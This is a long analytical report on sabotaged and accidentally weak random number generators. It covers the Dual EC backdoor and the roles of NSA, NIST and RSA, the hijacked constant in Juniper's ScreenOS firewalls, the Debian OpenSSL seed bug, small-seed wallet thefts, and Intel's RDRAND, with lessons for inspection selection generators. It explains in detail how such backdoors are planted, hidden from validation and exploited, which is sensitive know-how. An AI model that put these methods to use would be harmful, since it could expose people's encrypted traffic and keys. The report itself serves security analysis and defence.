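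Barker replied that November that NIST would not withdraw the algorithm, because it had "no evidence" that anybody held the secret or ever would. That was probably true, but it was a poor reason to keep Dual EC. A designer who kept e would leave no trace in the standard, so critics could never have produced the evidence NIST wanted. An inspecting party that demanded proof of sabotage before replacing a suspect selection generator would likewise be asking for evidence that critics could not produce.

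### The RSA contract

Dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, and RSA Security's BSAFE used it by default, although many cryptographers had assumed after 2007 that it was abandoned. In the December 2013 Reuters article *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) cited two sources familiar with the contract who said RSA had received $10 million to make the NSA's generator the default. This was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as an advance in security.

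In iTnews' longer version of the story, *RSA paid $10m by NSA for encryption backdoor*, former employees say the deal raised no alarm because business managers, not technical staff, handled it. The article also cites an unnamed official who said that RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST approved it, and that the NSA then used the algorithm's early use inside the government as an argument for approval. This fits Kelsey's recollection that existing products were a reason to keep the old points, although Kelsey doesn't name the vendor.

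RSA denied making a secret contract to put a generator it knew was flawed into its products. It said that it had chosen the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in the field, that customers could pick other generators, and that after 2007 it had relied on NIST to settle the matter. In *RSA Conference Keynote Address*, Coviello (2014), the company's chairman, did not mention the $10 million but added that RSA had needed a generator that would pass certification, because by then it sold its encryption tools mostly to the US government and its suppliers.

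Princeton's CITP, a technology policy centre, finds it plausible that RSA did not know about the flaw when it signed. But RSA's denial does not explain why it kept Dual EC as the default after 2007. Certification was a reason to offer Dual EC as an option, but not a reason to make it the default, since NIST had approved three other generators and did not recommend any as a default.

So RSA deferred to NIST, NIST deferred to the NSA on elliptic curves, and the NSA could point to products already in use. Kelsey ended a 2013 talk with the question "Transitive trust?" None of these organisations had established where Q came from, although each approval looked like an independent check.

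### The Snowden documents and the NSA's side

On 5 September 2013, three news organisations published a joint investigation based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, Ball, Borger and colleagues described a programme costing more than $250 million a year to make commercial products "exploitable". A 2013 budget request included the aim of influencing encryption standards. In memos, the NSA called the effort to get one standard adopted "a challenge in finesse" and noted that "eventually, N.S.A. became the sole editor".

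The article doesn't name the standard, but it describes one that NIST adopted in 2006 and ISO adopted later, and in which two Microsoft cryptographers found a weakness in 2007. That description fits Dual EC, except that ISO published first. The New York Times named Dual EC five days later, according to a summary in the Benton Institute's *Government Announces Steps to Restore Confidence on Encryption Standards*. In the first article, the reporters wrote that the memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The passages they quote are about writing and promoting the standard, and don't mention the points or a secret number. The US intelligence director's office replied that defeating adversaries' encryption was part of the agencies' job and complained that the stories had revealed classified details, but it did not address any particular standard.

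Richard George, who was technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, gave a more innocent account in a talk in May 2014. He said the NSA wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow. According to George, the agency only asked NIST to keep its points in the standard, and others could use whatever points they liked. He also said that no critic had generated their own points and shown that the attack worked in real life, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted a paper doing so the month before.

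Other records support some of George's account. Kelsey also reports that the NSA was willing to let others generate points, and the algorithm really was slow enough to put most people off. But Menn's sources said that the NSA paid RSA to make Dual EC the default. If they were right, it is hard to see why the NSA would have done so while expecting no other users. George's account also doesn't explain why Johnson could not discuss a canonical Q. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either point. George may have been sincere and still not known everything, since the NSA has one branch that protects communications and another that intercepts them. Coviello complained that outsiders often couldn't tell which of the two they were dealing with.

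Nobody has published d, and no public document shows that the NSA kept it. This doesn't count for much either way, because we would expect the same silence whether the agency had kept d or thrown it away. The case against the NSA is circumstantial but strong. The agency chose Q in secret and blocked a choice that would have made the back door much harder to keep, and its own memos describe manoeuvring to get a standard adopted. To reject the points, NIST needed to know only that their supplier could have kept d and had an interest in doing so.

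### What NIST changed

NIST reopened the standard for comment on 10 September 2013 and advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. The comments persuaded it that the public had no confidence in the algorithm. In April 2014 it published a draft without Dual EC and said it planned no transition period for existing users. The final revision came out on 24 June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

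Kelsey blamed the failure on NIST's dependence on the NSA, poor record-keeping, an editor who championed Dual EC, and an editing committee that ignored or played down outside criticism. NIST called in outside experts as well. One of them, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, found NIST's explanations plausible but noted that the reviewers had not seen the source documents. In remarks quoted in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, he said it was therefore impossible to tell whether the NSA had also put pressure on NIST's staff or managers, and difficult even to decide whether NIST had weakened the standard deliberately.

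Under the rules that NIST adopted in 2016, contributors must submit proposals for a standard in writing, and NIST credits the NSA by name when the NSA helps design a standard. Kelsey had also promised that NIST would publicly answer every public comment, and that algorithms from the NSA would need public analysis before NIST considered them. By 2019 NIST had more than three times as many cryptographers as when it approved Dual EC. It also hosts visiting researchers, some sponsored by foreign governments.

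NIST still has a legal duty to consult the NSA, and the law can keep the names of NSA staff secret. Kelsey judged in 2015 that the procedural changes might help but were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual EC. Kelsey thought more independent expertise and a willingness to treat insiders as possible attackers would help more.

The 2015 revision kept the three other generators. One of them, Hash_DRBG, also came from the NSA, but NIST modified it extensively, and it has no constants like P and Q. NIST's rules for combining the generators with entropy sources, which were still a draft in 2013, became final in 2025.

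## How did Juniper's firewalls come to use an intruder's constant?

In 2012 an intruder broke into Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of network equipment, and replaced the point Q in its firewall software. Juniper then shipped the intruder's Q in official releases for about three years. Anyone who knew the matching d and recorded encrypted traffic passing through the firewalls could read much of it. The intruder had to change very little, because Juniper's engineers had already made the software exploitable in 2008.

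The firewalls, sold as NetScreen, also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between, for example, a branch office and its headquarters. Their operating system was called ScreenOS. Juniper has said little about the fault, so most public knowledge of it comes from reverse engineering. Several of the researchers who had attacked the four TLS libraries in 2014 reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS releases. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) reports their results, and *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) is a shorter version.

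### Five changes in one release

ScreenOS 6.1 took its random numbers from X9.31, a conventional deterministic generator. Version 6.2, which Juniper released in October 2008, added Dual EC in front of it. Dual EC was supposed to supply seeds to X9.31, and only the output of X9.31 was supposed to leave the generator. This is a common precaution, and it would have blocked the known attack, which needs raw Dual EC output. Juniper also used a Q of its own. (Kelsey knew of nobody who had generated fresh points, but Juniper later said that it had.)

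Checkoway and colleagues found five relevant differences between the two versions:

| Feature | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 | What the change gave to a holder of d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of seeds for X9.31 | Entropy from the system | Dual EC with Juniper's Q | A generator that d can break |
| Reseeding | Every 10,000 calls | Every call | Dual EC runs each time |
| Loop counter and output buffer | Separate from the reseeding routine | Global, so shared with it | Raw Dual EC output gets out |
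| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | A whole block, plus two bytes to check guesses |
| Queue of ready-made nonces | No | Yes | One connection is often enough |

The attack depends on all of the first four. Without the fifth, an eavesdropper could still have used a nonce from one connection to decrypt later ones.

As far as the researchers know, Juniper's engineers wrote all five changes. Some of the changes have plausible innocent explanations. A draft of *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* estimated that Dual EC takes about 125 times as long as X9.31 to produce 32 bytes, which is a good reason to prepare nonces in advance. The nonces may have grown because the rewritten generator produced 32 bytes at a time instead of 20. The researchers found it harder to see why anyone would make the loop counter global.

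### Why X9.31 never ran

The counter records how many of the 32 output bytes the program has filled. When some other part of ScreenOS 6.2 needs random numbers, the following happens:

1. The main routine sets the counter to 0.
2. In the default configuration, it then calls the reseeding routine.
3. The reseeding routine runs Dual EC and puts the 32 bytes of output in the output buffer. It copies the first 8 bytes to X9.31 as a seed and the other 24 as a key.
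4. The reseeding routine sets the counter to 32.
5. The main routine reaches a loop that should run X9.31 four times, writing 8 bytes to the output buffer on each pass. The loop continues only while the counter is 31 or less. The counter is already 32, so the program skips the loop.
6. The caller collects the contents of the output buffer, which are still the 32 bytes from Dual EC.

In version 6.1 the counter was a local variable, so the reseeding routine couldn't change it. If Juniper had kept it local, sharing the buffer would have been harmless, because X9.31 would have overwritten the Dual EC bytes before anyone saw them.

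The fault is easy to miss because each routine makes sense when read alone, and the names "seed" and "key" suggest that X9.31 is about to use those values. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in this routine failed to find it before another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out on Twitter. An undocumented command turns off the reseeding, which lets X9.31 run but creates a different weakness. The first output after a reseed contains the seed and key that X9.31 will use next, so an eavesdropper who captures that output may not even need d.

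Green, one of the team, had explained in Cryptography Engineering's *On the Juniper backdoor* that following Dual EC with a second generator is safe only if no small bug ever leaks about 30 bytes of Dual EC's raw output. Checkoway and colleagues suggest hashing a generator's output before sending it as a nonce, or using one generator for nonces and another for keys.

### From a nonce to the traffic

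A VPN connection starts with a handshake called Internet Key Exchange (IKE). Each side picks a secret random number, computes a public value from it, and sends that value along with a nonce. Each side then combines its own secret number with the other's public value to compute the same shared secret, which they use to derive the encryption keys. An eavesdropper who can predict the firewall's secret number can compute the shared secret too.

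IKE allows nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, and most devices send 20. A 20-byte nonce would have left the holder of d with 96 bits to guess, which is too many to search. ScreenOS 6.2 sends 32-byte nonces, which contain 30 bytes from one Dual EC block and two from the next. Shumow and Ferguson used the same amount of output in their experiments, and it is usually enough to narrow the state to between one and three possibilities.

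As with SChannel, a nonce exposes the secret number of its own connection only if the firewall generates the nonce first. ScreenOS usually does, because of the way it fills its queues of nonces and secret numbers, although the code for the handshake message suggests the opposite order by putting the public value before the nonce. At startup, a firewall with one VPN configuration fills its queue of nonces with the generator's first four outputs, and then its queue of secret numbers with the fifth and sixth. The first connection uses output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret number, so the attacker can recover the generator's state from output 1 and compute output 5. The firewall then refills the queue of nonces before the queue of secret numbers, so the next connection has the same weakness. The nonce may not be generated first when connections arrive fast enough to empty the queues,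 or when the firewall uses several types of key exchange. The attacker then needs a nonce from an earlier connection.

The difficulty of the attack also depends on how the two sides prove their identities. In the older version of IKE, one rarely discussed option encrypts the nonces, which stops the attack. Another option mixes a password into the keys, so the attacker has to guess the password as well. That is often easy. One VPN provider, for example, told its customers to use "vpnserver". The newer version, IKEv2, is easier to attack because it doesn't mix the password into the keys.

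To test this, the team bought a Juniper Secure Services Gateway 550M and generated its own d and Q. It put its Q into ScreenOS 6.3.0r12, the first release in the 6.3 series to contain the intruder's Q, and adjusted the self-test and a checksum to match. The device had no certificate for checking signatures on new software, so it accepted the altered version. The team then set up three VPNs: IKEv1 with a password, IKEv1 with a signing certificate, and IKEv2 with a password. It connected to each from an ordinary VPN program and recorded the traffic.

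They decrypted each of the three connections using only its own recorded packets, except that the older IKE with a password also required the password. They already knew it, but a real attacker would have had to guess it. The experiment is strong evidence that the intruder could read VPN traffic, if the intruder kept d. It can't show whether the intruder read any, and Juniper warned customers in 2015 that there was no way to detect this.

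### The 2012 replacement

The intruder's Q first appeared in releases from August and September 2012. Besides Q, the intruder changed only the stored answer for a known-answer test, a self-test in which the device runs Dual EC on a fixed input and compares the output with that answer. Changing Q changes the output, so the device would have failed the test if the intruder had kept the old answer.

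Somebody also added a password to the software that gave full control of the firewall to anyone who used it to log in remotely. It was there by April 2013, according to Checkoway and colleagues, who examined the releases. Bloomberg News' *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) puts this second intrusion in 2014, but the release dates seem to rule that out. The password looked like debugging code and had no apparent connection to the generator.

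In October 2013, after the Snowden documents had revived suspicion of Dual EC, Juniper published a notice assuring customers that ScreenOS used "self-generated basis points" and passed the output of Dual EC through X9.31. Both statements were wrong by then, though Juniper apparently didn't know it. ScreenOS was shipping with the intruder's Q, and X9.31 hadn't run by default for five years.

Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. It gave few details, but outsiders compared the old and new software and saw that Juniper had repaired the VPN by replacing a few constants. Two days later, ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) connected the constants with Dual EC and described Juniper, which used its own Q, as having taken a generator with a back door but "changed the locks".

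Juniper's first repair only restored its old Q, leaving in place Dual EC and the bug that exposed Dual EC's output. Restoring the old Q shut out the intruder, but the firewalls were secure only if nobody knew the d behind it. Juniper has never explained how it generated that Q. In January 2016, after press coverage of the team's findings, Juniper promised to replace both Dual EC and X9.31 with the generator from its newer operating system, SC Media reported.

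Outsiders have no publicly known way to compute d. In December 2026 the NSA and its British counterpart warned of a cryptographic discovery that they won't describe. Mattke (2026), in *AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else*, links it to Chrome's plan to stop trusting certain P-256 keys in March 2027. But this isn't evidence that anyone can compute the d behind Juniper's Q.

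### Why validation and testing missed it

An accredited laboratory had tested ScreenOS for FIPS validation, with X9.31 as the approved generator, and passed it. The X9.31 algorithm was sound, but the code that should have run it skipped it every time, and the laboratory didn't notice. ScreenOS had the required checks that X9.31 never repeats a block, but in the decompiled code they sit inside the skipped loop, so they never ran.

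The laboratory may not have been looking for Dual EC. Green (2021) points out in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming* that Juniper's public certification documents listed another algorithm and didn't mention Dual EC. Juniper never sought FIPS validation for Dual EC, and couldn't have got it with its own Q because NIST accepted only the official points. Checkoway and colleagues think a coverage analysis, which records the parts of a program that run, might have exposed the dead loop.

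Testing the output would not have revealed the replacement of Q, because to anyone without d, output made with the intruder's Q looks the same as output made with Juniper's. ScreenOS's Dual EC did have a visible flaw, which the laboratory also missed. Because of a programming error, the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero. A sound generator would avoid zeros in both positions for 600 nonces in a row less than 1% of the time. The flaw came from Juniper's code and was there before and after 2012, so it could help someone recognise a ScreenOS firewall but not determine whose Q it used.

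Anyone could have discovered the change by extracting the values of Q from two releases of the software and comparing them, but it seems that nobody outside Juniper did so until the company announced the problem.

### Who asked for Dual EC, and who replaced Q

Members of the US Congress began asking Juniper about the case in a June 2020 letter, which Sen. Ron Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*. They learned that Juniper had added Dual EC "at the request of a customer", according to the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch, but the company would not name the customer or say whether it was a government agency. Juniper had told a researcher much the same in a 2016 message seen by Reuters. It also told Congress that it had never investigated why it adopted Dual EC. SecurityWeek reported that, according to Juniper, nobody involved in the decision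 still worked there.

In January 2021 some of the lawmakers asked the NSA whether it had requested Dual EC, or points other than the official ones, in Juniper's products. Senator Wyden later said the agency refused to answer his questions. NSA officials had told his staff in 2018 about a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC, but the agency then said it couldn't find the report.

In September 2021, Bloomberg News identified the customer as the Department of Defense, citing a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all anonymous. They said that the Department had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper agreed although its engineers knew that some experts suspected a back door. The Department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper. The account fits Juniper's own statement about a customer, and having four sources makes it more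 credible than one would, but no public document confirms it. It also doesn't explain the choice of Q. If the Department only wanted an approved standard, it is odd that Juniper delivered a version that couldn't pass FIPS validation.

Nobody has since explained where Juniper's Q came from. Other suspicious constants have turned out to be innocent. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers at Anthropic worked out how an NSA employee had produced the constants behind NIST's elliptic curves, including P-256, and found no back door. Juniper's old emails and development records may explain its Q, but outsiders can't see them.

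Juniper has not named the intruder, but it told Congress that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had gained access to its source code and got around the measures protecting it (Juniper Networks, 2020). As of January 2021, the US government had published no finding on who was responsible, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*.

Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators blamed the Chinese government. Bloomberg, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, named the hackers as a group called APT 5, which it links to that government. According to these sources, the hackers stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper discovered the theft but took it for ordinary industrial espionage. The hackers soon came back and altered Q on a server where Juniper prepared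 new releases. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. The two reports agree, but they may rest on the same investigation, and none of its technical evidence is public.

### Taking over a back door

Juniper told Congress that the intrusion "was neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. Green told CyberScoop that this is technically true, because the hackers didn't use Dual EC to get in. But Dual EC made their job much easier once they were inside. Putting a comparable back door into a product that lacked one would have taken far more extensive changes, which a Juniper programmer would have been more likely to notice. In ScreenOS they only needed to replace a constant and the answer to one test.

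A back door built for one party can therefore end up serving another. In a letter quoted in FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021), the lawmakers wrote that Juniper's back door remained, "but now under the control of the unknown hackers". They noted that many US government agencies used the firewalls. If the Department of Defense did insist on Dual EC, it helped a foreign power spy on the United States.

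The lawmakers' description assumes that somebody held the key before 2012, which is unproven. If Juniper chose its Q at random and nobody knew d, the intruder created a back door from parts that Juniper had left in place, rather than taking over a working one. If somebody did know the old d and was using it, that party would have found in 2012 that it could no longer read traffic from newly updated firewalls, and would have had a strong reason to keep quiet about why.

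The same could happen to a selection generator. Suppose the inspecting party supplies one based on Dual EC and feels safe because only its own officials know d. If the host party breaks into the supplier's network and replaces Q and the stored test answer, the generator still passes its self-test, and its output still looks random. If the published selections expose enough of that output, the host can predict where the inspectors will go next. Like Juniper, the inspecting party would have delivered the sabotaged product itself, in good faith. It could catch the replacement by comparing Q in the finished product with a copy kept where the intruder couldn't reach it.

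## What happens when a generator is weak by accident?

From September 2006 to May 2008, computers running Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, made cryptographic keys from seeds with about 15 bits of entropy. A volunteer had removed a line of code to stop a warning, and for 20 months nobody noticed that the line also fed entropy into the generator. Ubuntu and other systems built on Debian inherited the fault.

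### Two identical lines

Debian's encryption relied heavily on OpenSSL, whose generator keeps its state in a pool. Programs seed the pool by calling RAND_add, which mixes bytes into it, and get random numbers by calling RAND_bytes. Before RAND_bytes writes its output into the memory that the caller provides, it also mixes that memory's existing contents into the pool. OpenSSL's developers thought these leftovers might add a little entropy and couldn't do any harm.

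Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, warns when a program uses memory before anything has been written to it. OpenSSL set off so many of these warnings that programmers had trouble seeing the real errors. Two OpenSSL routines, RAND_bytes and RAND_add, did their mixing with the same line of code, MD_Update(&m,buf,j). Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, explains that deleting the line from RAND_bytes does the pool very little harm, and that OpenSSL had a switch for doing so. But deleting it from RAND_add stops all entropy from getting into the pool.

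A user reported the warnings on 19 April 2006 (Debian, *Bug#363516*, 2006). On 1 May the Debian maintainer asked about both lines on the OpenSSL developers' mailing list, in an exchange reprinted in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008). The maintainer quoted the lines without naming the routines around them, suggested removing both, and admitted to having "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG". Someone with an openssl.org address answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Using only OpenSSL's own switch would have been safe, and a second person, who also agreed to the removal, mentioned that the switch had been enough to silence the warnings in a test.

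Debian dates the first weak keys from 17 September and marked the report as fixed on 14 May. Some of Cox's readers objected that the OpenSSL developer had approved a change for debugging, not for release, and Cox conceded that the messages could mean that. Cox thinks an OpenSSL developer who saw the old and new versions of the file side by side would probably have caught the mistake.

### How many streams were left

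After the change, RAND_add still mixed in the length of each block of bytes but ignored the contents. The pool always started as zeros, and the only unpredictable value that still reached it was the process number, which the operating system gives to each running program. RAND_bytes mixes it in so that two copies of a program don't produce the same output. Linux by default numbered processes from 1 to 32,767 and then started again, so a given program on a given type of machine could produce only 32,767 different streams. An attacker could list all of these streams by running the same program once for each process number.

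Published totals differ because they count different things. Debian counts three types of machine, since the generator mixes in the process number exactly as it sits in memory, and the layout varies with the processor:

32,767 process numbers × 3 machine types = 98,301 streams

Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, counted the keys that OpenSSL's key-making command could produce. The command looks in the user's home directory for a file called .rnd, which is meant to supply extra entropy. The faulty version ignored the contents, but the key still depended on whether the file was there. If it was missing, older and newer versions of OpenSSL behaved differently. That makes three cases for each machine type:

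32,768 process numbers × 3 machine types × 3 cases = 294,912 keys of each size

They also allowed one more process number than Debian did, which accounts for nine of the keys. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) gives the same total and credits it to them. Neither figure covers every variation. Böck's talk *badkeys*, about a tool for finding broken keys, lists others, including other processor families, and reports that every existing collection of the weak keys was incomplete. But a few more variations add only a few bits of entropy, and an attacker could generate all 294,912 keys of one size in hours or days.

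Testing the generator's output would not have helped. Cox notes that the numbers from any single run looked perfectly random, and that the fault showed only when someone compared runs. If every run had produced the same numbers, someone would probably have noticed quickly, but the process number varied the output just enough to hide the problem. Luciano Bello seems to have discovered it by accident. In a chat log quoted under Cox's article, Bello recalls needing a lot of prime numbers and getting some more than once.

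Enright, Rescorla and colleagues (2008), in *(in)secure.iacr.org*, found the same clue, identical keys, in web certificates from different issuers, and believed that the major issuers had seen such duplicates themselves.

### Years of leftover keys

Debian announced the fault on 13 May 2008. Two days later, a reader commenting on Edge's article pointed to lists of the weak keys that the Metasploit security project had published. An attacker could look up a server's public key in these lists and find the matching private key.

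Installing the corrected software did not fix existing keys. Administrators had to make new ones and, for most web servers, get new certificates. Users had also copied their weak public keys to servers that had never run Debian, to log in there. Each DSA signature also needs a fresh secret number, and anyone who guesses that number can compute the signing key. Even a strong DSA key was therefore at risk if its owner had used it on an affected machine. Debian suspended key-based logins to its own computers and reset every password.

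Yilek and colleagues measured how quickly web servers replaced their weak keys. Starting four days after the announcement, they contacted 59,100 addresses about once a day for 173 days. People at the University of California, San Diego had recently visited these addresses over encrypted connections. Of the 51,838 that answered at some point, 751 had weak keys. By the end, 507 had switched to sound keys, 206 still had weak ones and 38 had stopped responding.

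Earlier studies of serious software flaws had found many repairs in the first few weeks and very few after that. In this case, repairs continued slowly for almost six months, partly because administrators were replacing expiring certificates anyway. Administrators had some reason to wait, because an attacker with a server's old key could go on impersonating it even after it got a new one. Many programs didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked.

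The researchers saw 34 cases in which a server's new certificate had a weak key, like the old one. In 16 of them, the same issuer had renewed the certificate on the same key. Another 22 servers went from a sound key to a weak one during the study. Even the website of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, secure.iacr.org, had a weak certificate until 30 May.

Heninger reports that in 2013 another team found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 servers that accept remote logins, or 0.34% of those using the common RSA type of key. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024), Böck checked the keys that organisations publish so that others can verify their email. Of 355,055 records with RSA keys, 855 had weak keys, including some belonging to Cisco, Oracle and Entrust, which sells certificates. Böck could forge signed email from any of the affected organisations.

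The 855 records contained only 22 different keys, and 777 had the same one, mostly because they pointed to a single email company. Böck guesses that many organisations set up email signing in 2007, when the standard was new and the Debian fault was active, and never changed their keys, which the standard doesn't require them to do. One provider refused to believe the warning because it no longer used the key, but a forger could use the key for as long as it stayed published.

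### Other small seeds

In 2012 Heninger and three colleagues collected millions of public keys from the internet and found another way to expose weak generators. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Factoring one such product is very hard, but if two products share a prime, that prime is their greatest common divisor, which is easy to compute. For example, the greatest common divisor of 143 and 187 is 11, and dividing by it gives 143 = 11 × 13 and 187 = 11 × 17.

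Large random primes should never coincide, but the team recovered the private keys of 64,081 web servers this way. Most of the weak keys came from routers, firewalls and similar devices, which often make their keys when first switched on, before gathering any entropy. Two devices could start with the same entropy pool and choose the same first prime. OpenSSL then mixed in the time, so if their clocks had moved apart by a second, they chose different second primes. One IBM product chose from only nine primes, so it could make only 36 different keys. The largest group of broken keys came from a Juniper product line other than the ScreenOS firewalls.

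In 2023 the research group Milk Sad traced unexplained thefts from cryptocurrency wallets to small seeds in Libbitcoin Explorer, a program that made the wallets' secret keys. Its seed command used the Mersenne Twister, a deterministic generator not designed for secrets, and started it from 32 bits of the system time. A user could ask for a 256-bit key, but NIST's *CVE-2023-39910 Detail* confirms that the entropy was limited to 32 bits "regardless of settings". That leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds, which a computer testing a million a second would exhaust in 72 minutes.

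Honolulu Bit Devs' *Milk Sad*, a copy of the group's summary, reports about $900,000 in thefts and more than 2,600 weak wallets found. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39910* (2023), the software's maker replied that its documentation had advised against using the command. The first count of wallets was far too low because the group had checked only the first key drawn from each seed, while one unknown owner had used other software to draw many keys in a row from each. Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025) reports that this owner's collection contained 227,294 wallets, all with small sums, and that unknown people had since emptied them.

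A much larger loss has become a dispute between governments. Late in 2020, more than 127,000 bitcoins left wallets belonging to LuBian, a Chinese group that pooled computers to earn bitcoin. In October 2025, the US government asked a court for ownership of about 127,271 bitcoins that it already held, worth some $15 billion (Baker McKenzie, *Department of Justice seizes about 15 billion in bitcoin*, 2025). It had charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, and it based its claim on laws covering the proceeds of fraud and money laundering (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025).

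China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied in November that these were the coins missing from LuBian, and that US government hackers may have taken them in 2020. In its report, which ChainCatcher published in English, the agency blames keys made from 32-bit random numbers instead of 256-bit ones. CryptoSlate's *No credible evidence US government hacked Chinese Bitcoin wallets* notes that Western researchers also blame a random-number flaw but don't name a state. According to Caixin Global's *China suggests US role in 15 billion bitcoin hack* (2025), the Department of Justice has not explained how it got the keys.

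The Chinese account is possible, but the flaw isn't evidence for it, because almost anyone could have searched a 32-bit space. The US could also have got the keys later from whoever took the coins.

### Telling accident from sabotage

Anyone who learned of these faults could exploit them, and outsiders found them by noticing thefts or repeated numbers. By contrast, only someone who holds d can use the back door in Dual EC, and it leaves no trace in the output. If someone had planted the Debian fault deliberately, they would also have exposed its users to any criminal or rival agency that learned of it.

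Keeping a back door exclusive matters much less in a selection generator. A host party that supplied a generator with a weak seed would lose little if the inspecting party could also predict the draw, since the inspectors are entitled to know where they are going. The weakness would also be harder to notice than Debian's. Bello saw repeats after making many primes. A selection generator seeded once from 15 bits might never repeat, even though the host could predict every draw after the first.

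A host caught with a weak generator could also claim it was an accident and point to plenty of innocent examples. AMD, for instance, had to correct a fault in its processors' generators in 2025.

There is good evidence that Debian's error was innocent. The warnings were real, the maintainer asked about the exact lines in public, and the error affected the project's own computers. But a patient saboteur could have left much the same evidence by picking a genuine warning, asking a vague question and waiting for a busy expert to say yes. The ScreenOS researchers had dozens of releases to compare and still couldn't tell whether the shared loop counter was deliberate. Private messages or a confession might settle such a case, but a state under suspicion is unlikely to provide either.

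It is much easier to show that a seed was too small than to prove that someone made it small on purpose, so a treaty could require a new generator and a repeat of the affected draws whenever a seed was too small, regardless of intent.

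## Why do engineers hesitate to rely on the generator inside a processor?

Most processors in today's PCs and servers contain their own generator, which a program can read with an instruction called RDRAND. Engineers hesitate to rely on it because outsiders would have no easy way to tell if the maker had put in a back door, though nobody has shown that a maker deliberately did so. The chip encrypts the numbers as its last step, so they look random even if there was no real randomness to begin with. The usual precaution is to mix the chip's numbers with numbers from other sources. This works well against a source that is merely bad, but less well against one that can read the other sources' numbers before producing its own.

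### From noise to numbers

Intel introduced RDRAND with its Ivy Bridge processors, which it released in 2012. Hamburg, Kocher and Marson (2012), in *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator*, describe four stages:

1. **Noise source.** A small circuit starts out balanced between two stable states, and the thermal motion of electrons tips it into one or the other. This gives one bit, and the circuit repeats the process about three billion times a second. After each bit, it shifts a little electric charge to make the opposite result slightly likelier next time, which keeps it close to balance.
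2. **Health test.** The chip counts how often each of six short patterns appears in every block of 256 bits. A healthy block has between 110 and 164 ones, for example. The test only catches a source that has badly broken down, such as one stuck at 0.
3. **Conditioner.** The raw bits are somewhat biased, so the chip condenses 512 of them into 256 using the AES encryption standard, which scrambles a 128-bit block under a key. At this stage the key is the same in every chip and isn't secret, because the aim is only to mix the bits thoroughly.
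4. **Deterministic generator.** The conditioned bits refresh a secret key and a counter. To produce output, the chip adds 1 to the counter and encrypts it with AES under the secret key.

RDRAND returns up to 64 bits from the fourth stage. Under light load the chip reseeds before every 128-bit block of output, and according to Intel's current guide (2025), it never produces more than 1,022 numbers from one seed. A later generation of processors added a second instruction, RDSEED, which takes its bits from the conditioner and which Intel intends for seeding other generators. A program that needs a 256-bit seed can join four RDSEED values, but joining RDRAND values never gives more than the 128-bit strength of the AES key used to generate them.

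Both instructions also set the carry flag, a one-bit signal inside the processor. A 1 means the number is good and a 0 means no number was available, so programs have to check the flag every time.

### Why software sees only finished output

Test versions of the chip can export the raw noise bits, but Intel disables this on the chips it sells. Intel explains in its guide that attackers might also use the usual test connections, which could undermine the generator's security. Instead, the chip tests itself at startup. It first runs a known-answer test on its own logic, comparing only a checksum of the result, and then runs the health test on real noise.

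As Hamburg and colleagues point out, the later stages make a fault in the noise source harder to see. They tried the health test with an optional filter placed in front of it, and many blocks passed even when the source was stuck at 1 for 96% of the time. Software could not have noticed either, because AES would have made the output look fine. (Intel left the filter off in the first chips.)

Encryption would hide sabotage in the same way. In a July 2012 message to other Linux developers, Ts'o (2012), who maintained the Linux generator, described how a chip could ignore its noise source and encrypt 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key known to the NSA. Without the key, nobody could distinguish its output from that of a chip that used its noise source. Anyone with the key could decrypt one block of output, read the counter, and compute every later number.

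This back door is simpler than the one in Dual EC, but its owner would have to store the key in every chip, and someone who took a chip apart might find it. Dual EC avoids this risk because its code doesn't contain the secret number d.

### What outside reviewers could check

Hamburg, Kocher and Marson worked for Cryptography Research, a company that Intel paid to review the design. Intel gave them detailed documents and let them question its main developers. They had no Ivy Bridge processors, so they analysed data that Intel had collected from pre-production chips.

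In measurements of raw bits from 45 chips, one value was typically about 12 percentage points more common than the other, and in the worst chip the gap was almost 25 points. Even so, the most pessimistic estimate for the worst chips was above the half bit of entropy per raw bit that the design needs. The margin is much wider at startup, when the chip condenses more than 33,000 raw bits into its first 128-bit key, so about 0.004 bits of entropy in each raw bit would be enough.

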